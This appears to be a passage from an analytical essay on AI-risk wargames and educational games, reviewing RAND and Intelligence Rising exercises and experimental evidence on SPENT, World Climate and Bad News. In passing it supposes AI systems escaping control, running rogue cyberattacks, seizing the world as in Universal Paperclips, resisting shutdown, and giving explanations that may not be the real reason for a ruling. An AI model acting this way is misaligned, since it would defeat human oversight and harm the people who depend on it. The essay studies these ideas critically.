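Most exercises for officials are about responding to an AI crisis, with the race to build AI only as background. In an early one, held in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, the US government's cybersecurity agency and companies including OpenAI and Nvidia simulated an attack on an AI system. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

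In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations he had faced.

RAND, an American research institute, ran the largest series. Its *Infinite Potential* report on losing control of AI covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. A second report, on AI's effects on the economy and society, also covers 26 games, some of which may be the same because the two reports share a scenario. The games in the second report usually lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players. Players included former government officials, business leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

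In RAND's standard format, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends what the president should do.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions of one scenario. American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which is repairing the weaknesses in Chinese networks that American spies have been using. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and phone companies. The evidence points to China, but the AI could also be acting without orders, or somebody else could be taking advantage of the confusion.

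Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the AI. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They were ready to take these risks without knowing how good the Chinese system was or who was behind the attacks.

Uncertainty about who was responsible caused trouble in other scenarios too. In one where rogue AI agents carried out a worldwide cyberattack, RAND found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Players in Europe lost response time arguing about what kind of crisis they were in. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, these players wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national emergency.

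In the economic games, players worried that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China would put many people out of work and cause unrest at home, and that slowing down would give China an advantage. RAND reports that the players "found no easy answer".

In July 2026, members of Congress took part in an exercise hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. The scenario was set in 2027, during a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. An AI agent trained on public information about both countries' cyber strategies simulated attacks on American ports, railways and utilities, and the members had to decide what to defend first.

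Michael McCaul, the Republican congressman who led the members' participation, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the United States should gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race", and that "the risks of falling behind are far too great". Avin's team would hardly welcome that lesson from the exercise. McCaul may have thought so beforehand, but the scenario gave him no reason to reconsider, because China attacked with AI and nobody lost control of an AI they had built too quickly.

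### What other players add

Players in *Intelligence Rising* may make the careless decisions themselves, so they can't blame the designers as easily as players of *Universal Paperclips* can blame Lantz if they find its supervisors too careless.

No rule requires Alphabet to break its promise in the example above. The people playing Alphabet may want AI to be safe and believe that Tencent's players want the same, but they can't see what Tencent is doing and don't want to be left behind. Tencent's players reason the same way. After a few turns, the teams can end up with a dangerous AI that none of them wanted, even though each could defend every choice it made. A solo game could include reckless computer rivals, but the game's rules would make them reckless.

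RAND's cyber sessions show only one side of a race. The players took risks because they feared a rival, but they all played the American side and the scenario supplied China's moves, so there was no Chinese team that might have been just as afraid. In *Intelligence Rising*, people also play the rival, and after the game they can explain that they raced because they thought the other team was racing.

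Role-play may also exaggerate how reckless people are. Nobody is harmed when a game ends in catastrophe, and people told to play a chief executive may race because they think that is what chief executives do. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who saw the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they had been given. But real executives have roles and incentives too, so this effect is partly realistic. The exercises give good reason to think that sensible people can race into a danger they all want to avoid, but they can't establish how likely the people who run AI companies and governments are to do it.

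### Who decides what happens

An exercise can end in disaster because the facilitator expects one. The facilitator decides whether compliance with a treaty can be checked, whether spies succeed and whether an advanced AI is safe, so the same choices could lead to catastrophe in one session and prosperity in another. A player in an AI Futures exercise that lasted more than six hours wished they could trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the response depended on the quick judgements the facilitator had time to make.

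The rules of *Intelligence Rising* also assume that radically transformative AI is possible. It is at the end of the game's technology tree, and teams whose research goes well can reach it in the 2030s. Someone who expects such AI in a hundred years, or never, will find nothing in the game to change their mind. CSER lists making this kind of AI and its risks "feel more plausible" among the game's purposes, which is reasonable only if the teacher has other grounds for thinking the risks are real.

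An exercise's questions can shape its findings. RAND's players repeatedly concluded that governments need "playbooks", or plans prepared in advance. They may be right, but RAND was collecting the playbooks that players thought necessary, so the word was bound to appear in the results.

Avin and colleagues' main safeguard is a discussion at the end, in which the facilitator reveals what was secret and players record any rulings they disagree with. This helps when players know something the facilitator doesn't. It helps less when they share the facilitator's assumptions, as the many players from the AI risk community probably did. Most players had some idea of what a US president cares about, but many knew little about running an AI laboratory and had to rely on the facilitator for that knowledge.

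Defenders can also reply that these exercises explore possibilities and don't predict the future. In the early, unstructured games, Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. A game with forty actions would include about four of these, and if they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 10,000. The ending of such a game is not a forecast, but the game may reveal a danger nobody had considered. The defenders' reply works as long as nobody cites the results as evidence of where the race is heading. A member of the *AI 2027* team came close to doing so when a critic suggested ways the humans in the scenario might respond to a dangerous AI. He answered that none of this had happened in the team's wargames, though he allowed that the players might have lacked imagination.

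There is some evidence that role-play can predict decisions. Avin and colleagues describe research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong, who asked people to forecast what the two sides in various conflicts would do. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups who took on the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the real decisions. This supports using role-play to study how governments and companies might bargain, but it doesn't support a facilitator's ruling that an AI has escaped, because an escape depends on how the technology works, not on what people decide.

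Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, made a role-play inspired by *AI 2027* that uses an AI game master instead of a human facilitator. Five teams submit their plans to the AI, which considers them together and writes what happens next. The game uses no dice, and its designers promise that the outcome depends on strategy and negotiation, not luck. But it also depends on the language model's predictions, which are based partly on what its training data says about AI races. Players can ask a human facilitator to explain a ruling and argue about it afterwards. They can also ask the AI for an explanation, but they have no way to know whether it gives the real reason for the ruling.

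## Experiments on whether games change what people know and believe

No controlled test of *Universal Paperclips* or any other game about AI risk seems to have been published. Such a test would randomly assign half of a group to play a game and then compare what the two halves knew or believed about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on four years of *Intelligence Rising*, but they examined what the facilitators had learned rather than how the players had changed.

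The closest evidence comes from experiments on games about school subjects, poverty, climate change and fake news. It can't show whether Lantz's game teaches anyone about AI, but it suggests how large an effect to expect and what could go wrong.

### Games compared with ordinary teaching

*A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined 39 studies of games made for teaching, with 5,547 participants in total. In each study, one group learned from a game while another learned the same material from lectures, textbooks, exercises or a mixture of these.

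To compare tests with different scoring, Wouters and colleagues calculated an *effect size* for each study, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around the average, an effect size of 0.29 means the game group scored 2.9 points higher on average.

The average effect size was 0.29 in favour of games, which means the typical player did better than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect size was 0.36 on later tests, usually taken one to five weeks after the lessons. The games did not reliably motivate people more than ordinary teaching did, though motivation is a common reason for using them.

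Individual comparisons ranged from −1.60, where the game was far worse, to 2.22, where it was far better. Some kinds of study gave much better results than others:

| Comparisons included | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| One session of play | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| Several sessions | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Game alone | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Game plus other teaching | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
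| Game against reading or lectures | 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.33 |
| Random assignment | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| No random assignment | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

The interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the games may have had no advantage.

The most worrying result is that most of the games' advantage disappeared in studies that used random assignment. If a school lets its keenest teacher try the game, that class may do better because of the teacher, and random assignment rules out this explanation.

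The categories in the table overlap, so it is hard to tell which feature matters. Wouters and colleagues point out that nearly all the studies comparing games with reading or lectures used a single session. Games may have done poorly in those studies because people played too briefly, not because reading is especially effective. In nine comparisons that tested people twice after one session, the effect size rose from 0.14 on the first test to 0.40 on the later one. Some players may have kept playing in their own time, or the first test may have missed what they had learned.

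Most people play *Universal Paperclips* alone and without accompanying teaching, which puts them in the less promising categories. The game's length and simple graphics count in its favour. It takes longer to play than the single sessions in these studies, which lasted between 18 minutes and three hours. It also looks like a spreadsheet, and games with simple, schematic graphics had an effect size of 0.46, against 0.14 for realistic ones.

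Wouters and colleagues suggest that players often learn how to do something without being able to explain it, and that discussion or exercises help them put it into words. They cite an earlier meta-analysis by Sitzmann in which people who had only a simulation game learned less than the comparison group. The MetaFilter user who mined the entire Earth in Universal Paperclips and then asked what the lesson was is consistent with this. Someone can become very good at the game without being able to state the orthogonality thesis, and a short conversation afterwards might help them more than another hour of play.

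These studies tested subjects such as biology, mathematics and languages, where teachers know the right answers. There are also right answers about what Bostrom's argument says, so a game could plausibly teach that. But nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a meta-analysis of school subjects gives no reason to expect that a game will make players' estimates more accurate.

### Playing a month in poverty

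*SPENT* is a free online game that an advertising agency designed in 2011 to make people more sympathetic to the poor. The player is an unemployed single parent with 1,000 dollars who has to get through 30 days. If the car breaks down, paying for the repair may leave too little for rent, while taking the bus may make the player late for work and get them fired.

The game can move people. According to *Why are the Poor Poor and Why Does it Matter?*, an account of the research that followed, the researcher Dylan Wiwad sent it to his collaborators in December 2016 and learned a few days later that someone had made a charitable donation in his name.

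Earlier that year, Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, had published much less encouraging results. They recruited 227 American adults online and randomly assigned them to play *SPENT*, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play an unrelated game about natural disasters. These were the average answers afterwards:

| | Unrelated game | Played *SPENT* | Watched *SPENT* |
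|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic feelings (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.98 | 3.46 |
| Belief that poor people control their situation (1 to 6) | 3.18 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
| Warmth towards the poor (1 to 50) | 32.5 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1 to 6) | 4.23 | 4.39 | 4.72 |

People who watched differed significantly from those who played the unrelated game on all four measures, while people who played *SPENT* differed only in feeling more sympathetic.

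Roussos and Dovidio concluded that playing had no positive effect on attitudes, but their data don't rule one out. After they adjusted for age, gender, income and politics, watching raised warmth by 4.0 points and playing raised it by 1.9. Dividing by the spread of scores gives effect sizes of about 0.42 and 0.20. The interval for playing runs from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 4.9, so playing may have had no effect or one as large as watching did. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities, or to show convincingly that watching works better.

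The researchers had expected playing to have two opposing effects. It would make people more sympathetic, but it would also give them a sense of control, and someone who gets through the month by choosing carefully may decide that poor people could do the same. Players did feel more in control than watchers, averaging 3.4 against 2.5 on a six-point scale, but they did not become more likely to think that poor people control their own situation. Players who lasted the whole month even tended to be slightly more sympathetic, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

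A second experiment gave the explanation some support. Roussos and Dovidio had 47 undergraduates play either *SPENT* or a game about recycling in Cairo. At least a week earlier, the students had answered questions about their belief in meritocracy, the idea that people generally succeed through ability and effort. Overall, attitudes did not differ between the two groups. But among students with little belief in meritocracy, those who played *SPENT* were about 1.5 points colder towards the poor on an 11-point scale than those who played the recycling game, and more inclined to blame the poor for their poverty.

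Splitting 47 students by game and by belief leaves only about 12 in each of four groups, and the questions about meritocracy did not measure a single attitude very consistently. Designers should check for this possible backfire, but establishing it would take a larger experiment.

Later experiments with *SPENT* were more favourable. *Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020) describes the work of Wiwad and his colleagues, who divided about 600 students into two groups and had one group play. Five months later, the players were more likely to recognise that circumstances cause poverty, and less supportive of economic inequality. These findings may be consistent with the 2016 results, because a larger experiment can detect a smaller effect, and Wiwad's team asked about the causes of poverty, while the earlier study's main question was how warmly people felt towards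 the poor.

*Experiencing poverty in an online simulation* (Bachen, Raphael and colleagues, 2019) found that players supported policies to help the poor more than a control group did, and gave marginally more money to charity. But they were less likely than the control group to sign an online petition for a higher minimum wage, which a survey of their opinions alone would have missed.

The idea that playing gives people a sense of control matters for AI games, though the evidence for it is weak. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player chooses every step of the takeover, so they might conclude that the disaster happened because somebody chose it. That is close to the version of the paperclip story that Yudkowsky rejects. In games about running an AI company, a player who wins by being careful might conclude that the industry only needs sensible managers.

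The comparison with *SPENT* has limits. That game is about real people whom players may already blame for their problems, and the backfire worked through blame. Players don't blame a paperclip maximizer in this way. Roussos and Dovidio also cite research in which Israeli Jews and Palestinians who played an educational game about their conflict understood it in a more nuanced way and felt more positive about each other. They suggest that games meant to inform may avoid some of the problems of games meant to make players identify with someone. *Universal Paperclips* does a little of both, so it isn't clear which results apply to it.

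### A climate negotiation with a scientific model

*World Climate* is a role-play of the United Nations climate talks, so it resembles *Intelligence Rising* more than *Universal Paperclips*. Participants represent different delegations and try to negotiate an agreement that meets international climate goals. The organisers enter the delegates' decisions into a computer model called C-ROADS, which immediately calculates their effect on the climate. The delegates see the results and can negotiate again if their promises are too weak.

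*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 role-play sessions in eight countries. Afterwards, people knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and wanted to learn and do more. MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reports that 81% became more motivated to combat climate change. The gains were just as strong among Americans who opposed regulation of free markets, a group more likely than others to deny climate change.

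This last result makes it less likely that the game only works on people who already agree with it. Rooney-Varga and colleagues also found that people whose sense of urgency increased tended to want to learn more and take more action. This is evidence against the idea that more facts from scientists would be enough to make the public act, and it supports designing games to make players feel something.

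But surveys before and after a session can't show that the game caused any change in people's answers. After hours of negotiating over the climate, participants can guess what the organisers hope to hear. They might also have learned as much from a good lecture, and testing that requires giving some of them the lecture instead.

An AI version would also lack anything like C-ROADS, a model that climate scientists can check against measurements and whose results players and organisers can't change by arguing. Exercises about AI rely on the facilitator's judgement instead. Research outside the game supports much of the worry that people take away from *World Climate*, but greater worry after an AI exercise would count as a success on the same survey whether or not the facilitator's assumptions were right.

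### Suspicion or better judgement?

*Bad News* is a browser game in which the player builds a following by spreading fake news. Its designers hoped that using manipulative tricks would help players notice them elsewhere. Psychologists call this approach *inoculation*, because a small dose of manipulation is supposed to protect people against larger ones. Researchers have argued about whether the game teaches people to recognise manipulation or just makes them suspicious of everything.

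Most early studies asked people to rate true and fake news before and after they played, and usually included a control group that played an unrelated game. Players became better at identifying fake stories as fake. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* why this doesn't show that they learned to tell true stories from fake ones. A person's answers depend on both their *discrimination*, which is how well they can tell the two apart, and their *bias*, which is how readily they call any story fake. Someone who calls every story fake will catch all the fake ones, even if they can't distinguish them from true ones.

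Suppose a player judges 100 fake stories and 100 true ones. The game could change the answers in two different ways:

| | Fake stories called fake | True stories called fake | Correct answers out of 200 | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.09 |
| After, if more suspicious | 75 | 34 | 141 | 1.09 |
| After, if more discerning | 75 | 20 | 155 | 1.52 |

The last column uses a standard measure from signal detection theory, a method for separating discrimination from bias:

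d′ = z(share of fake stories called fake) − z(share of true stories called fake)

Here z converts a share into the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. The player catches 15 more fake stories in both cases. In the first case, the player also rejects 14 more true stories and is no better at telling fake from true.

*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using a related method that draws on people's full range of ratings. It found that the games had not improved players' ability to tell true news from fake, and warned that the games might even do harm. People who trust accurate news less are worse informed, even if they also believe less fake news.

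*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026), a larger reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, came to the opposite conclusion. It found that games and videos both made people better at telling reliable information from unreliable information, without making them more suspicious overall. Both sides have some stake in the result. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the larger analysis, helped to create *Bad News*, and the critics have their own training method, which they tested in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023).

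The larger analysis deserves more weight because it covers far more people and accounts for the critics' objection. Still, researchers using similar methods disagreed about whether these games improve judgement at all, so any improvement is probably not large. The videos also worked, which suggests that playing may not be essential.

The problem could be worse for a game about AI. *Universal Paperclips* contains only one AI for most of its length, and that AI takes over the world. A player could fairly conclude from the plot that helpful machines should never be trusted, but might then be equally suspicious of harmless ones, such as spam filters. *Bad News* players can practise on true and fake stories afterwards and find out which they got right, but nobody can yet check a prediction that a particular AI would take over the world if it could.

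Researchers could test discernment on the argument itself by describing one AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and another whose goal is to make only ten. Someone who has understood instrumental convergence will distinguish between the two, unlike someone who has only become afraid of AI.

### Games and stories about AI

Researchers have begun to test games that teach how present-day AI works. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes the party game *IMAGINAITION*, in which players learn about generative AI by thinking about prompts. Ten groups of three played online for an hour, and 13 of the 30 players considered themselves novices. Before and after the game, the researchers graded each player's understanding of how the AI behaves as accurate (1), unclear (0) or flawed (−1).

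The grading separates a player who still has no idea from one who has learned something false, whereas an ordinary quiz gives zero for both a blank answer and a confident mistake. A test of *Universal Paperclips* would need the same distinction, because a player could come away believing that companies program a goal directly into an AI.

All 30 people played, so the effect of the game can't be separated from that of an hour's conversation about AI. Most of the groups were made up of friends, who may have taught each other. Because AI changes quickly, the researchers also asked about garbled text and distorted bodies in AI images, which the latest models no longer produce, to find out whose knowledge was out of date.

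There is also a little evidence that a short text can change what people expect from AI. The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot study with 42 people and a scenario in which AI leads to a conflict between nations. The scenario raised their estimate of the chance that the United States and China would agree to a robust pause in AI development from 13% to 19%. Their estimate for a jointly monitored international project rose from 13% to 20%. With so few people, these changes could easily be due to chance, and the author called for larger experiments.

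In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), the blog Slate Star Codex gave readers one of two versions of a test, depending on whether their surname began with A to M or N to Z. One participant had trouble answering because they found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine superintelligent if its goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, which is an objection to the orthogonality thesis. Playing Universal Paperclips for a few hours, and pursuing that goal as cleverly as possible, might make the idea feel less strange to them, or it might just give them a reason to dislike the game.

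### An experiment with the game, an essay and a video

A direct test could randomly assign adults to four groups. The first would play *Universal Paperclips*. The second would read an essay explaining the same ideas, and the third would watch a recording of someone else playing, as in the *SPENT* experiment. The fourth would play *Cookie Clicker*, which also has rising numbers but isn't about AI. Half of each group would then discuss the experience for 15 minutes, since games seem to teach more when people also learn in other ways.

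The game takes hours, which makes it hard to compare with a video or an essay. Researchers could speed up the game so that people finish it in about two hours, and cut the video to the same length. The essay might take 20 minutes, and making people reread it for two hours would be unrealistic, so the researchers should report the gain per hour as well as the total. If the essay had an effect size of 0.2 and the game 0.3, the game would have taught more in total, but the essay would have taught four times as much per hour.

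The questions should keep understanding separate from belief:

- **Reasoning from a strange goal.** An AI wants only to have as many staples as possible. Curing a disease would cost it 1,000 staples, but grateful people would give it enough steel for a million. Does it cure the disease? Would it still do so if nobody offered any steel? The answers are yes and no, and a player who has learned to think like Lantz's AI should find them easy.
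- **Discernment.** Half of the cases would describe an AI that has a good reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown, and half an AI that does not. Calling every AI dangerous would earn no credit for discrimination.
- **Growth.** A patch of weed covers one square metre and doubles every week. After 12 weeks it covers 4,096 square metres, but someone who expects it to add a square metre a week will say 13. Some questions should describe weed that really does grow by a square metre a week, to catch people who have merely learned to give enormous answers.
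- **Likelihood.** Some people would estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Others, chosen at random from the same group, would estimate the chance that it does so by winning people's trust and then taking over. If the players gave the second event a higher estimate, they would be committing the conjunction fallacy.
- **Action.** The researchers could offer people the chance to sign a petition or donate part of their payment, because the *SPENT* players' actions did not always match their opinions.

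Participants should answer questions about their existing views at least a week before the experiment, so that the questions don't give away its purpose. They should take the main test immediately after the experiment and again five months later, the interval after which Wiwad's team still found an effect of *SPENT*.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about 15.7 / d² people, where d is the effect size. The figures from Wouters and colleagues give a sense of the range:

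| Expected effect size | Where it comes from | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | Several sessions of play | 54 | 216 |
| 0.29 | All comparisons | 187 | 748 |
| 0.10 | One session of play | 1,570 | 6,280 |

A study with 750 people would be affordable, but it could easily miss an effect as small as the average for a single session. A difference between the game and the essay may be harder to detect than one between the game and *Cookie Clicker*, because the essay should teach people something too.

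The researchers should also ask players who quit to take the tests, and count them as players. If a third of the players get bored and quit, those who remain probably enjoy the game more and may care more about AI, so comparing only them with the readers would overstate the game's effect.

If watching worked as well as playing, that would count against Nguyen's idea that players need to borrow the goal. If the *Cookie Clicker* group improved just as much on the questions about growth, the story about AI would be unnecessary for that lesson. The results would best support Yudkowsky's claim if players became much better at predicting what the staple machine would do, whether or not they thought a catastrophe more likely. If they thought a catastrophe more likely but reasoned no better about the staple machine, the game would have persuaded them of a conclusion without teaching them the argument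 for it.
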